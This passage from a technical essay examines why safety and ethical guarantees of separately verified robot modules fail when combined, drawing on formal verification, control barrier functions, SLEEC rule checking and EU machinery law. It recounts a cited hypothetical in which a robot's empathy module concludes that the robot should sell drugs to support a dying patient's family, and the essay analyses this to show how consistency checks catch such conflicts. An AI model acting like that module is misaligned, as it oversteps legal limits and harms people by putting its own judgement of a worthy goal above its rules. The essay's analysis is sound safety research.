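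Settings are easy to overlook. In ROS 2, one node can change another's parameters while both are running. If the gripper module stores its 20-newton limit as a parameter, another module could raise it to 40, and a proof that treated the limit as a constant would no longer apply. The detainee module also changed another module's environment when it introduced prisoners, which the self-defence module had never had to deal with.

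### The guarantees do not add up

Even if every assumption holds, the modules' guarantees may be weaker than the property the robot needs. Suppose a robot's hand must never move faster than 1 metre per second near people. The driving module never moves the base faster than 0.6 metres per second, and the arm module never moves the hand faster than 0.6 metres per second relative to the base. If the robot reaches forward while driving forward, the hand can move at 1.2 metres per second, even though neither developer made a mistake.

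Abadi and Lamport's rule for composing specifications requires, as a separate condition, a proof that the components' guarantees together imply the guarantee wanted of the whole. Alpern and Schneider show that the intersection of two safety properties is also a safety property, so the integrator of this robot does get one, a limit of 1.2 metres per second, but it is the wrong limit. Luckcuck and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own method for ROS, the specifications of individual nodes still need validation against the system's actual requirements.

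The integrator could divide the allowance and limit each module to 0.5 metres per second. This restores the guarantee, but it slows the arm even when the base is standing still. A limit on the sum of the two speeds would be less restrictive, but each module would need the other's current speed, so neither developer could verify the limit alone.

### The motors execute something else

A proof about one module's commands does not cover the robot while an arbiter such as twist_mux is forwarding another module's commands. Even when both modules have a proof of the same property, the robot can still violate it.

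Suppose two modules each publish ten velocity commands per second, and each has the safety property that its successive commands never differ by more than 0.05 metres per second. One module is driving the robot forwards at 0.5 metres per second when the arbiter switches to the other, which has been publishing −0.5 metres per second. The executed command changes by 1 metre per second within a tenth of a second, twenty times the limit, and the objects on the robot's tray fall off. Both modules still satisfy the property, but the robot violates it because the motors receive a command from one module followed by a command from the other.

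An arbiter that averages commands has a different weakness, which is that it can execute a command that no module issued. If one module steers left around a pillar and the other steers right by the same amount, the robot drives straight into the pillar, even if both modules have been proved to avoid obstacles.

Imposing the limit after the arbiter, in the last node before the motors, fixes the jump. The favourable case then applies to the commands the robot actually receives. The pillar is harder to deal with, because a node that receives only velocities cannot detect that driving straight ahead is dangerous. It would also need the pillar's position, so its proof would again depend on another module's data.

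### Modules block each other

A module can refrain from harmful acts by itself, but it usually needs other modules to cooperate before it can finish a task. Suppose a fetching module controls the arm and waits for the base to become free, while a docking module controls the base and waits for the arm to fold. Each would eventually finish if the other released what it holds, but neither does, so both wait forever.

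Abadi and Lamport use a smaller example with the same structure. One component eventually sends a 1 if it eventually receives a 2, and the other eventually sends a 2 if it eventually receives a 1. Both can meet their specifications by waiting for the other's message, in which case neither sends anything. If we replace "eventually" with "never", so that each component never sends its number if it never receives the other's, the combined guarantee holds because neither component can be the first to break it.

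The proof of the favourable case does not cover liveness properties, because it relied on a violation appearing in a finite beginning of a run. Every finite beginning of the blocked robot's run looks acceptable, since the arm might still fold in the next second. Only the infinite run, in which the arm never folds, violates the property, and the fetching module had no such run in an environment that always released the base.

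Two liveness properties can also be incompatible without any waiting. Alpern and Schneider consider the set of runs that eventually stay in state $a$ forever and the set that eventually stay in a different state $b$ forever. Each set is a liveness property, because after any finite beginning the system could still settle in the required state, but no run belongs to both. Likewise, a charging module that eventually parks the robot at its charger for good is incompatible with a guard module that eventually parks it at the front door for good.

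Adding a deadline to an "eventually" property makes it a safety property, as it did for the drone's parachute, but does not make it easier to preserve. "The arm folds within ten seconds" is false if the environment prevents the module from using the arm for eleven seconds. A developer who tries to prove the property in every environment will fail, and the failure is a useful warning that the guarantee depends on the environment.

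Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Keep the tray level until the robot reaches the bed" divides into "the tray never tilts before the robot reaches the bed" and "the robot eventually reaches the bed". A second module that blocks the base would violate only the liveness part. Safety properties alone are a poor specification because, as Abadi and Lamport note, a system that does nothing satisfies all of them. A deadlocked robot could pass a long list of safety checks without ever bringing the patient dinner.

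### Secrets and other properties of sets of traces

An observer could judge each of the properties so far from a single run, but secrecy can't be judged that way. Suppose a home robot reports over open radio whether its owner is at home. To hide the answer from eavesdroppers, its status module combines it with a random bit from the substrate, broadcasting 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. The receiving server has the random bit, so it can recover the answer. A separate diagnostics module broadcasts the latest random bit so that technicians can check that the generator works.

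Either module alone gives away nothing. The status message may be 0 or 1 whether or not the owner is at home, and the diagnostic message has no connection with the owner. With both modules running, four combinations remain:

| Owner at home | Random bit | Status message | Diagnostic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The owner is out if the two messages are equal and at home if they differ. Installing the second module only removed traces, as in the favourable case, but here their removal revealed the secret. An eavesdropper learns something only by ruling out alternatives, and the second module has left fewer of them to rule out.

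*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the general account. An ordinary trace property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it judges all the possible runs of a system together. Removing traces can break a hyperproperty, though never a trace property. In the paper's example, a program may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If removing some of its behaviours leaves it always outputting the secret bit, its output reveals the secret.

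Averages over all runs behave similarly. Suppose a hospital robot must answer calls within 60 seconds on average, and its three possible runs take 30, 60 and 90 seconds. If a new module rules out the 30-second run, the average rises to 75 seconds, and the robot misses its target even though it has gained no new behaviour.

Computer security researchers studied this problem well before humanoid robots had installable apps. Daryl McCullough addressed it in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). Noninterference requires that removing the commands of users with access to secrets would not change what other users see. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a 1996 technical report by Brackin, Foley and colleagues, including McCullough, discusses a related property, deducibility security, which requires that an observer can never rule out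 any sequence of secret inputs. The report explains that two processes can each have this property while an observer who combines their outputs learns something neither would reveal alone.

In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) explains why Abadi and Lamport's composition rule does not settle such cases. The rule applies to properties of individual traces, whereas secrecy is a property of a set of traces. He then examines which secrecy properties still hold when two systems are connected in different ways. The properties he studies hold when the systems run side by side with no connection. This result does not apply to the home robot because its two modules share a random bit. If each module had its own random generator, the two messages together would reveal nothing.

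Connecting the systems makes more difference. In a cascade, one system's output is the other's input. With feedback, the second system also sends something back to the first. McLean's results for two systems that both have the property are as follows.

| Property | What it requires | In a cascade | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Any possible secret activity can accompany any possible public activity | survives | survives |
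| Noninference | Deleting all secret activity from a possible run leaves another possible run | survives | survives |
| Generalized noninterference | Any secret inputs can accompany any public activity, though the secret outputs may change | survives | depends on the systems |
| Generalized noninference | Deleting the secret inputs leaves a possible run with the same public activity, though the secret outputs may change | survives | depends on the systems |

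McLean advises designers to avoid feedback where they can. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that composing systems without feedback preserves noninterference, and described a way to compose them with feedback that also preserves it. Avoiding feedback is hard in robots, because a planner sends commands to the wheels, the wheels move the camera, and the camera's images go back to the planner.

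One can choose a stronger property that is preserved when modules are combined. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) proposed restrictiveness, which is designed so that secure components form a secure whole. Separability is simpler but demanding, because it forbids public events from influencing secret ones at all. A robot with this property could not send a confidential log of what visitors did in the living room.

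Clarkson and Schneider identify another group of secrecy properties that still hold when any traces are removed. One of them, observational determinism, requires that two runs that look the same to the public at the start continue to look the same. Two finite traces are enough to show a violation, so a verifier can run two copies of the robot side by side, with different secrets and the same public starting state, and check that no difference becomes visible. This turns secrecy into an ordinary safety property of the pair. However, a robot that meets this requirement cannot show any randomness in public. The status module would fail the check even on its own, because its messages depend on a random bit, so the owner would have to give up a way of hiding the secret that worked until the diagnostics module was added.

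### Feature interaction, from telephones to cars and drones

Telephone engineers ran into many of the same difficulties in the 1980s, when exchanges had become computers and telephone companies sold extra services one at a time. They called it the feature interaction problem when two features worked separately but did something unwanted together. For example, call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives on a busy line, while call forwarding on busy sends that call to another number. If a customer subscribes to both, the exchange has two incompatible instructions for the same event.

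Other interactions involve no such clash. Suppose Ann has blocked calls from her telephone to Carl's number, and Bob forwards his calls to Carl. Ann rings Bob and reaches Carl. Blocking met its specification, because Ann never dialled Carl's number, and so did forwarding. But Ann presumably cared about who answered, which neither specification covered.

Engineers now also study feature interaction in cars and drones, where features share a physical body as well as a computer. A car's cruise control and emergency braking can issue opposite commands, as in the call-waiting problem. Features can also interact through the car's motion, without exchanging messages. If a stability system brakes one wheel in a bend, the car slows down, and a cruise control that measures only speed opens the throttle to compensate.

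Cars and drones differ from telephone exchanges in two ways that matter for resolving conflicts between features. An exchange has a limited number of situations, such as "line busy" and "second call arriving", which an engineer can list. Two features of a drone may conflict only at certain combinations of speed, wind and distance, which tests can easily miss. However, a physical system allows compromises, such as braking half as hard, that are not possible when a call must either be forwarded or not.

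### No speed that satisfies both rules

A robot with a self-defence module and an ethical rule can have no acceptable command. Suppose it can only drive forwards or backwards in a corridor, at a velocity $v$ between −0.5 and 0.5 metres per second. An attacker is in front of it, and the self-defence module requires it to retreat at 0.2 metres per second or faster, so $v \le -0.2$. A bystander is behind it, and the ethical rule forbids reversing, so $v \ge 0$.

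The self-defence requirement alone allows velocities from −0.5 to −0.2, and the ethical rule alone allows those from 0 to 0.5, so no velocity satisfies both. Both developers can truthfully report that their requirement is always achievable with these motors, because each checked it against the motors and not against the other requirement. Standing still does not resolve the conflict, because it breaks the self-defence requirement.

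One remedy is to give one module fixed priority over the other. If the ethical rule ranks higher, the robot first restricts itself to velocities from 0 to 0.5 and then chooses the one closest to a retreat, which is 0, so it stands still and is hit. This fully protects the bystander, but the self-defence module's guarantee no longer holds whenever somebody stands behind the robot. If self-defence ranks higher, the robot backs into the bystander. A fixed priority is predictable and easy to explain, but it ignores how much is at stake. For example, a robot that ranks the ethical rule first would let an attacker destroy it rather than move one centimetre towards a person three metres away.

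The integrator can instead weaken both requirements and penalise the robot for the amount by which it misses each. Let $s_1$ be the shortfall in self-defence and $s_2$ the shortfall in the ethical rule:

$$\text{minimise } w_1 s_1^2 + w_2 s_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad v \le -0.2 + s_1,\quad v \ge -s_2$$

With equal weights, the robot reverses towards the bystander at 0.1 metres per second, which is still too slow to satisfy the self-defence module. It misses each requirement by 0.1. If the ethical rule's weight is nine times as large, the robot reverses at 0.02. This is close to the result of a strict priority, but the robot still slightly violates the more important rule. With any finite weights, it will violate that rule to some degree in every such conflict.

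If the penalties are proportional to the shortfalls rather than to their squares, the robot no longer compromises. It fully meets the requirement with the larger weight, and $v$ is either 0 or −0.2. An integrator who picks a penalty formula is therefore also deciding, perhaps without realising it, whether the robot may trade one person's safety against another interest.

It may be better to consider what the rules were for. The ethical rule forbids reversing, presumably to keep the robot from hitting the bystander. Reversing a little is harmless if the bystander is far enough away, so a rule that forbids reversing only when the bystander is too close would protect them just as well while restricting the robot less.

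### Combining control barrier functions

Control engineers have a standard way to write such a rule. A control barrier function $b$ measures how far the robot is from danger: it is positive in safe states and zero at the edge. The controller may choose only commands that satisfy

$$\dot b \ge -\alpha\, b$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $b$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. The condition implies $b(t) \ge b(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so a robot that starts in a safe state stays in one.

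In the corridor, let $d$ be the distance to the bystander and require at least 0.3 metres, so $b_1 = d - 0.3$. Let $e$ be the distance to the attacker and require at least 0.5 metres, so $b_2 = e - 0.5$. Suppose the bystander stands still, the attacker approaches at 0.3 metres per second, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. The two conditions become

$$-0.5\,(d - 0.3) \;\le\; v \;\le\; 0.5\,(e - 0.5) - 0.3$$

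With the attacker at 0.7 metres, the right-hand side is −0.2, the same retreat as before. With the bystander at 0.3 metres, the left-hand side is 0, so the rules conflict as before. But if the bystander is 1 metre away, the left-hand side is −0.35, and any velocity from −0.35 to −0.2 satisfies both rules. The rules now conflict only when the bystander is closer than 0.7 metres, rather than whenever somebody is behind the robot, and nobody had to rank them to achieve this.

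The robot respects all the limits if, in every state where all the barrier functions are non-negative, some command satisfies all the inequalities, and the controller always chooses such a command without erratic jumps. Each developer shows that the motors can always satisfy one inequality, but these separate proofs do not establish that the motors can satisfy all the inequalities at once.

The corridor fails this test. Both inequalities can hold only if the spare distances add up to at least 0.6 metres:

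$$(d - 0.3) + (e - 0.5) \ge 0.6$$

With the bystander at 1 metre and the attacker at 0.7, the margins beyond the required distances add up to 0.9 metres. When the robot reverses, it loses as much distance behind as it gains in front, so its movement doesn't change the sum. The attacker's approach reduces the sum by 0.3 metres every second. After one second, no velocity satisfies both inequalities. After three seconds, there is no longer room to keep both distances, even if the robot ignores the inequalities. A controller that checked for conflicts only at the start would miss this one.

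Engineers sometimes merge several barrier functions into one by taking the smallest value, here $\min(b_1, b_2)$. This gives a single number for the robot's distance from the nearest danger, but the conflict remains. If both functions reach zero together, the robot must have $v \ge 0$ for the bystander and $v \le -0.3$ for the attacker. No velocity satisfies both, so the merged function is not a valid barrier function for this robot, even though $b_1$ and $b_2$ each are.

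Controllers usually choose the permitted command closest to the one the robot would otherwise execute. When the inequalities conflict, no command is permitted, and the software needs a fallback. Designers commonly let the controller relax goals such as reaching a destination on time, but keep the safety limits strict. This works when only one side of the conflict is a safety limit. In the corridor both sides are, so the designer must again choose between giving one limit priority and compromising between them.

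A designer can also look for a smaller set of states from which the robot can always satisfy every limit, and keep the robot inside that set. The robot might stay out of narrow corridors when people are standing on both sides, although it then can't work there. Or it might have wheels that let it move sideways. In a room two metres wide, its options would then no longer depend only on the attacker and the bystander, and both original modules could keep their guarantees as long as nobody blocks the way to the side.

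## Checking the whole robot each time a module is installed

Once the owner installs the second module, the robot holds both rules. A program could then compare them and find the conflict before the robot moves, rather than after it meets an attacker and a bystander in the corridor. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015), in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, proposed building such a comparison into the base software of every robot. They also co-wrote the 2014 paper about Robert and the sparkbots.

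### The ethical substrate

Their chapter opens with a story set in 2084. A healthcare company runs humanoid robots that look after dying patients. The robots' lack of empathy is shortening the patients' lives and hurting profits, so the company buys a "deep-empathy" module called COLT. Its chief robotics officer sees no ethical or physical risk in COLT and approves it. One robot cares for a man with leukaemia whose six-year-old daughter will probably end up on the streets when he dies. The robot comes across a television drama in which a chemistry teacher with terminal cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT concludes that this is right and instructs the robot to do the same.

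The robots in the story have some built-in prohibitions, such as a ban on firing a loaded gun aimed at a person, but selling drugs violates none of them. To prevent this, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want every robot operating system to include an ethical substrate, a reasoning program that sits between all the higher modules and the robot's sensors and motors. It would have to approve every action from any module before the robot carried it out. Ideally, it would also have to approve every change to the software, including updates and removals.

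The chapter proposes putting this program in the operating system because anyone who can install a module can usually remove one. Suppose a military robot has excellent ethical controls, but only as a high-level module. Terrorists who steal the robot can delete the module and keep the rest. The chapter compares this to the speed limiters in many cars, which owners can disable without making the car any worse to drive. Its claim that an ethical substrate would make such tampering impossible seems too strong, since thieves who have the robot could also replace its operating system. The argument works better for ordinary owners, who add modules from a store and leave the base software alone.

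The laboratory's own system at the time fell short of the proposal. It had four levels of reasoning: a fast, shallow screening; analogies with past decisions; the deontic cognitive event calculus; and an extension of that calculus for counterfactuals. The robot platform used these levels only in situations the system classed as ethically charged, so many actions and all software changes bypassed them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge this and explain that they had no operating-system-level access to healthcare or military robots.

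### Declarations and the two checks

The ethical substrate works from the modules' declarations. In the chapter, the declaration of a module $M$ has four parts:

$$\langle M_{OB},\ M_{OP},\ M_{IM},\ KB_M \rangle$$

The first three list the obligatory, optional and forbidden (impermissible) states, and the fourth is the module's knowledge base. The robot has its own knowledge base, $KB_{Robot}$, and under the proposal it also has three lists, $R_{OB}$, $R_{OP}$ and $R_{IM}$.

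A local check examines one module at a time. The module fails if its declaration and the robot's knowledge base together lead to a contradiction, written $\bot$:

$$KB_{Robot} \cup KB_M \cup M_{OB} \cup M_{OP} \cup M_{IM} \vdash \bot$$

The global check adds the robot's own rules and pools the declarations of all the modules $M, N, \dots$:

$$KB_{Robot} \cup R_{OB} \cup R_{OP} \cup R_{IM} \cup \begin{pmatrix} KB_M \cup M_{OB} \cup M_{OP} \cup M_{IM} \\ \cup\ KB_N \cup N_{OB} \cup N_{OP} \cup N_{IM}\ \cup \dots \end{pmatrix} \vdash \bot$$

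The chapter also gives another form of the local check, which tests whether an obligatory action $s$ would make a forbidden action $p$ obligatory ($s \rightarrow O\,p$). The two forms are not equivalent, although the chapter treats them as if they were, because $O\,p$ contradicts $O\,\neg p$ only if the robot does $s$, which is what makes $O\,p$ hold. If the robot neglects $s$, it has failed in a duty, but the statements about it remain consistent.

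### Testing the drug-selling example

The chapter expresses the story in formal logic to show that the global check catches errors that local checks miss. Besides COLT, the robot has a module called GEN, which gathers information about the world.

| Statement | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| $O\,t$ | The robot ought to take care of the patient's needs | COLT |
| $n$ | The patient needs money | GEN |
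| $\neg l$ | The robot can do no other legal activity | GEN |
| $t$ | The robot takes care of the patient's needs | substrate |
| $t \wedge n \rightarrow g$ | If it does and the patient needs money, it gives him money | substrate |
| $g \rightarrow m$ | To give money, it must have money | substrate |
| $m \rightarrow d \vee l$ | To have money, it must sell drugs or do some other legal activity | substrate |
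| $d \rightarrow i$ | Selling drugs is an illegal act | substrate |
| $O\,\neg i$ | Illegal acts are forbidden | robot's own rules |

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that both modules pass the local check, while SNARK, an automatic theorem prover, finds a contradiction in the whole.

The illegal act follows from $t$ and $n$, which give $g$, then $m$, then $d \vee l$. Since $l$ is false, the robot sells drugs, and $i$ follows. This derivation never uses $O\,t$, the only statement that comes from COLT. The substrate's knowledge base already contains $t$, so the robot takes care of the patient's needs with or without the empathy module. GEN passes its local check only because that check leaves out the robot's ban on illegal acts. If the ban is enough to produce a contradiction, checking GEN against the robot's own rules would produce it before anyone bought COLT.

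Another problem is that the statements in the table are consistent in standard deontic logic. The robot does something illegal and ought not to, which is a broken duty of the same kind as Robert's. COLT's duty doesn't create a contradiction either. In standard deontic logic, $O\,p$ implies $O\,q$ if $p \rightarrow q$ is a theorem, meaning that it can be proved without any assumptions about the world. But $t \rightarrow i$ is not a theorem, because it depends on the patient's poverty and the robot's lack of legal options.

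Without this restriction, obligations would carry across every true conditional. Everything would then become obligatory as soon as a robot neglected one duty $p$, because a false $p$ makes $p \rightarrow q$ true for any $q$. SNARK's input presumably tied duties to facts more tightly than standard deontic logic does.

To get a version that needs both modules, we delete $t$ from the substrate and assume that the robot does what it ought to do. Without $t$, only COLT gives the robot a reason to take care of the patient's needs. For the two duties here, the assumption means $O\,t \rightarrow t$ and $O\,\neg i \rightarrow \neg i$.

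| Line | Statement | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $O\,t$ | COLT |
| 2 | $t$ | 1, obedience |
| 3 | $n$ | GEN |
| 4 | $g$ | 2, 3, substrate |
| 5 | $m$ | 4, substrate |
| 6 | $d \vee l$ | 5, substrate |
| 7 | $\neg l$ | GEN |
| 8 | $d$ | 6, 7 |
| 9 | $i$ | 8, substrate |
| 10 | $\neg i$ | robot's own ban, obedience |
| 11 | $\bot$ | 9, 10 |

Without COLT, the robot may ignore the patient's needs, in which case it needs no money and breaks no law. Without GEN, the patient may not need money. Either situation satisfies all the remaining statements, so neither module alone produces the contradiction.

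When obedience is assumed, the global check tests whether the robot can fulfil all its duties at once, given the facts. A broken duty becomes a contradiction only under this assumption, as in Robert's case. A robot that passes has duties that are compatible with each other and with the facts, but it may still disobey them.

### Rejection and repair

If a new module fails the global check, the robot can refuse to install it. This is safe, but whether a module is accepted then depends on the order of installation. For example, a robot that already has either GEN or COLT will reject the other.

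Alternatively, the ethical substrate can repair the modules. It first isolates a minimal set of premises that leads to the contradiction. It then looks for the fewest additions, deletions and other changes that make those premises consistent, a method borrowed from work on inconsistent databases. Finally, it applies these changes to the modules.

If we keep the assumption of obedience, deleting any one of eight statements is enough in the corrected example. The robot could delete its duty to take care of the patient's needs, the fact that he is poor, the statement that selling drugs is illegal, or its ban on illegal acts. Each deletion counts as one change, so the smallest-change rule doesn't favour any of them. The designer would have to rank the statements, for instance by protecting observed facts and legal prohibitions from deletion.

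A person would probably question the statement $t \wedge n \rightarrow g$. Looking after someone who needs money does not require handing over cash, since the robot could call a social worker instead ($w$). Replacing the statement with $t \wedge n \rightarrow g \vee w$ also takes one change, and it preserves both the duty of care and the law. But a program could find this repair only if its knowledge bases already contained the concept of a social worker.

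The last step, applying the repair to the module itself, is easy if the module is a list of rules. If the module is a neural network, the deleted statement may not correspond to any particular part of it, and retraining the network to remove one belief may alter others. The chapter describes this step only as the inverse of generating the declaration.

### What the checks leave open

GEN would not contain $n$ when it was installed, because it would not yet have encountered the patient, so a global check that day would find no contradiction. The contradiction would appear weeks later, when GEN received the information that the patient was poor. The ethical substrate would therefore have to repeat the check whenever relevant facts changed. To find the problem in advance, it would have to search for any possible situation in which the duties are incompatible.

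Removing a module requires a different test from installing one. In classical logic, deleting statements never creates a contradiction, so a consistent robot stays consistent when its owner removes a module. The consistency check would therefore approve removing a module that warns the robot about patients' allergies. To catch this, the ethical substrate would need a list of the information the robot must still have and the outcomes it must still prevent.

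Both checks also depend on the declarations being honest and complete. A missing statement cannot contradict anything, so makers who want their modules to pass have a reason to declare as little as possible. Whether a declaration is true has to be established separately. Even when makers are honest, differences in wording can hide a contradiction. If GEN reports "financial distress" and the substrate's rule mentions "needs money", no contradiction follows until someone adds a statement connecting the two.

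Translation is even harder for learned modules. If a language model plans a care robot's day, its declaration would have to cover how the model responds to requests nobody has thought of, and would need updating every time the maker retrained the model.

A program can always determine whether a finite set of statements in standard deontic logic is consistent, though it may take very long. No program can do this in all cases for first-order logic, which can express statements about "every patient" and "some drug". A systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none. An installer with a time limit must therefore decide whether to approve a module when the search has found nothing so far. Approving it risks overlooking a contradiction, and rejecting it may exclude a harmless module. The deontic cognitive event calculus, which Govindarajulu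 and Bringsjord prefer, is more expressive than first-order logic and has the same problem.

### The number of combinations

Twenty modules form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,576 subsets, including the empty one. Checking every subset would take a lot of work, and each new module doubles the number of subsets.

A verifier using classical logic can avoid most of this work. If the statements of all twenty modules are consistent when taken together, the statements of any subset of the modules are too, so checking the full set once is enough. But that check has to handle all the statements together, and it can get harder much faster than the number of statements grows.

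Subsets of the modules need checking when the full set fails and someone has to find out which modules are responsible, or when a store wants to tell owners which modules they may combine. A store with 200 apps, about as many as the Reachy Mini store had at its launch, has 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 triples. Subsets also need checking in logics with exceptions, where a safe set can contain an unsafe subset. For example, one module may supply the ranking that settles a conflict between two others, so removing it brings the conflict back.

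### Checking SLEEC rules in pairs

A group centred on the University of York has built software that searches for conflicts between rules across possible situations. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) introduced a language for such rules, called SLEEC rules after the initials. A rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", with an optional deadline and any number of exceptions that begin with "unless". All the rules for a robot use one list of defined events and measurements, which prevents them from using different words for the same thing. The group published its work in the *Journal of Systems and Software* in 2025.

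The software translates each rule into a process that allows some sequences of events, called traces, and blocks others. An event called *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time. To compare two rules, a model checker runs both processes together. The rules do not conflict if every trace $t_1$ that both processes allow has a possible continuation $t_2$ with at least one *tock* and at least one other event, so that time can always pass and the robot can always still do something.

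One of their examples is a firefighting drone with these two rules:

- When the battery is critical and the temperature is below 25 °C, go home within 1 minute.
- When the alarm sounds, do not go home for 5 minutes.

The second rule is meant to spare the operators at the drone's base from the noise. The model checker found a trace in which the battery becomes critical at 20 °C and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds, the first rule requires the drone to go home immediately and the second forbids it. If the drone had headed home at once, it would not have reached this point. A reported conflict therefore means that a robot obeying the rules can reach a point where it cannot satisfy them all, though a well-designed robot might avoid getting there.

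The software also looks for redundant rules. For example, the rule "Sound the alarm when the camera starts near a person" adds nothing if another rule requires the same response within two seconds. The extra rule is harmless, but verifying it would waste effort.

Yaman and colleagues check rules two at a time, and only if the rules share an event. They expect a robot to have at most tens of SLEEC rules, so there are few enough pairs to check, and each check is small. But pairwise checks would have missed the drug sale, because any two of COLT's duty, GEN's facts and the ban on illegal acts are compatible, even with the substrate's statements added. They conflict only when all three are present. Rules without a shared event can also interfere physically. If one rule makes a care robot sound a loud alarm and another makes it ask the patient for permission aloud, the patient may not hear the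 question.

Yaman and colleagues' study of a robot that helps people dress shows how a later requirement can conflict with rules that were consistent with each other. Only two of the robot's four rules shared an event, a call to the support service, and the software found no conflict between them. An engineer then applied an extra requirement that the robot call support within one minute of a fall. But one of the existing rules gave a user who abandoned dressing two minutes to agree to another attempt, and blocked the call during that time. If the user fell and then abandoned dressing, the robot could not satisfy both. They suggest relaxing the one-minute deadline or treating the two kinds of call as separate events, and leave the choice to the people responsible for the requirements.

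### Checking SLEEC rules as a whole

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, compare the pairwise method with LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that translates a whole set of rules into logic and analyses them together. They apply both to a robot that assists a person with mild impairments at home. One rule requires a call to the emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes if the person is on the floor, but forbids the call for four minutes if the person does not agree to it.

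Suppose the person falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01. The fire rule requires the robot to call by 12:03, but the refusal blocks every call until 12:04. The pairwise check finds this conflict, and Calinescu and colleagues resolve it by shortening the ban to one minute. The robot can then always call before the fire deadline, but if the alarm goes off just after the refusal, the call may still be delayed by most of a minute. Giving the fire rule priority would avoid this delay, and in their description of the running robot, a smoke alarm does override the refusal.

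The analysis of the whole set found a worse problem that involves no contradiction. The rules never let the robot call for help for an unconscious person, because that person cannot agree to it. Calinescu and colleagues change the exception so that it applies only if the person is responsive. To follow the new rule, the robot must be able to tell whether someone is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

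LEGOS-SLEEC can find this kind of fault because its users also enter what the robot must still be able to do and what it must never do. It then reports rules that are too restrictive, as here, and sets of rules that fail to prevent a listed harm. After a removal, the second kind of report would show that the robot had lost a rule it needed. However, the tool can only test for purposes and harms that somebody has listed.

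Finding a conflict does not settle which rule should give way. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one rule that requires the robot to notify a caregiver and another that blocks the notification. It traces the conflict to a trade-off between preventing harm and respecting the user's autonomy and privacy. Calinescu and colleagues mention a 2025 tool that uses a language model to help people understand such conflicts.

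Rules that contain the word "unless" can be hard to formalise, according to *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026). One of its examples is a robot that opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. Some earlier formalisations translated "unless" as "or". When a rule has two exceptions, this could give either $p \vee q \vee r$ or $(p \vee q) \wedge (p \vee r)$, which are not equivalent. If only $q$ is true, the first formula is true and the second is false. Two makers could therefore write conflicting declarations from the same English rule.

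Rules may also change while the robot is working. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built a system that lets engineers add and remove SLEEC rules as the robot runs. Their example, a humanoid in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes, has nine rules, some of which apply only at mealtimes or only during training. Nine rules form 36 pairs, but a mealtime rule and a training rule that never apply at the same time don't need to be compared. De Sanctis and colleagues report that applying the rules with their system adds negligible running time, but this doesn't include the new search for conflicts that a changed set of rules would need.

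### Ethics modules as device drivers

If one organisation issued all the ethical rules, it could check them against each other before any robot received them. In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, Ashby proposes a central authority, run by humans, that would issue standard ethics modules. These would work like device drivers, the small programs a computer needs to use a printer or camera. For example, a robot that carried a gun, gave tax advice and drove on roads would need valid modules for the gun law, tax code and traffic rules of the country it was in. If a module was missing, the robot would automatically lose the corresponding ability.

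The authority would sign each module cryptographically so that robots could detect forgeries. It would also send out updates when laws changed, even to robots whose manufacturers had gone out of business. Ashby also thinks the scheme would make it easier to assign blame. Suppose a self-driving car enters India and hits a cow to avoid a person, contrary to the Indian rules that Ashby imagines. If the car failed to switch to the Indian traffic module, its manufacturer is liable. If it switched but the module gave cows too low a priority, the module's provider may be liable.

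A valid signature shows who issued a module and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is compatible with other modules. For example, a police robot might have validly signed modules for pursuing suspects and for stopping at red lights, which could conflict during a chase. Ashby requires the values in an ethical scheme to have clear priorities, but these would settle the conflict only if they covered both modules. A central authority would be well placed to set such priorities because it would know all of its own modules. It would not know every ability module on the market, so somebody would still have to check how those affect the rules.

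### Software added later under EU law

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will require some people who modify machines to reassess them. It will apply from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, and the older Machinery Directive remains in force until then. The regulation's original text gave 14 January, and a table from IBF Solutions, a firm that gives courses on the new rules, shows the later correction.

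Under the Regulation, a "substantial modification" can be digital as well as physical, so software added after the sale can qualify. A change qualifies only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. A module that made a hospital's delivery robot lift patients might qualify, unless the manufacturer had planned for it, but a new screen colour would not. A manufacturer that opens an app store has arguably foreseen that owners will add modules, but it can hardly have foreseen every combination.

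Anyone who substantially modifies a machine counts as a manufacturer and must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the machine meets legal safety requirements, as Controls, Drives & Automation's *Machinery regulation gets an update* explains. Some learned modules will face a stricter procedure, because an outside body must certify any safety component that uses machine learning and can keep changing its behaviour, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* points to a gap left when the EU took machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems in 2026, since the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation.

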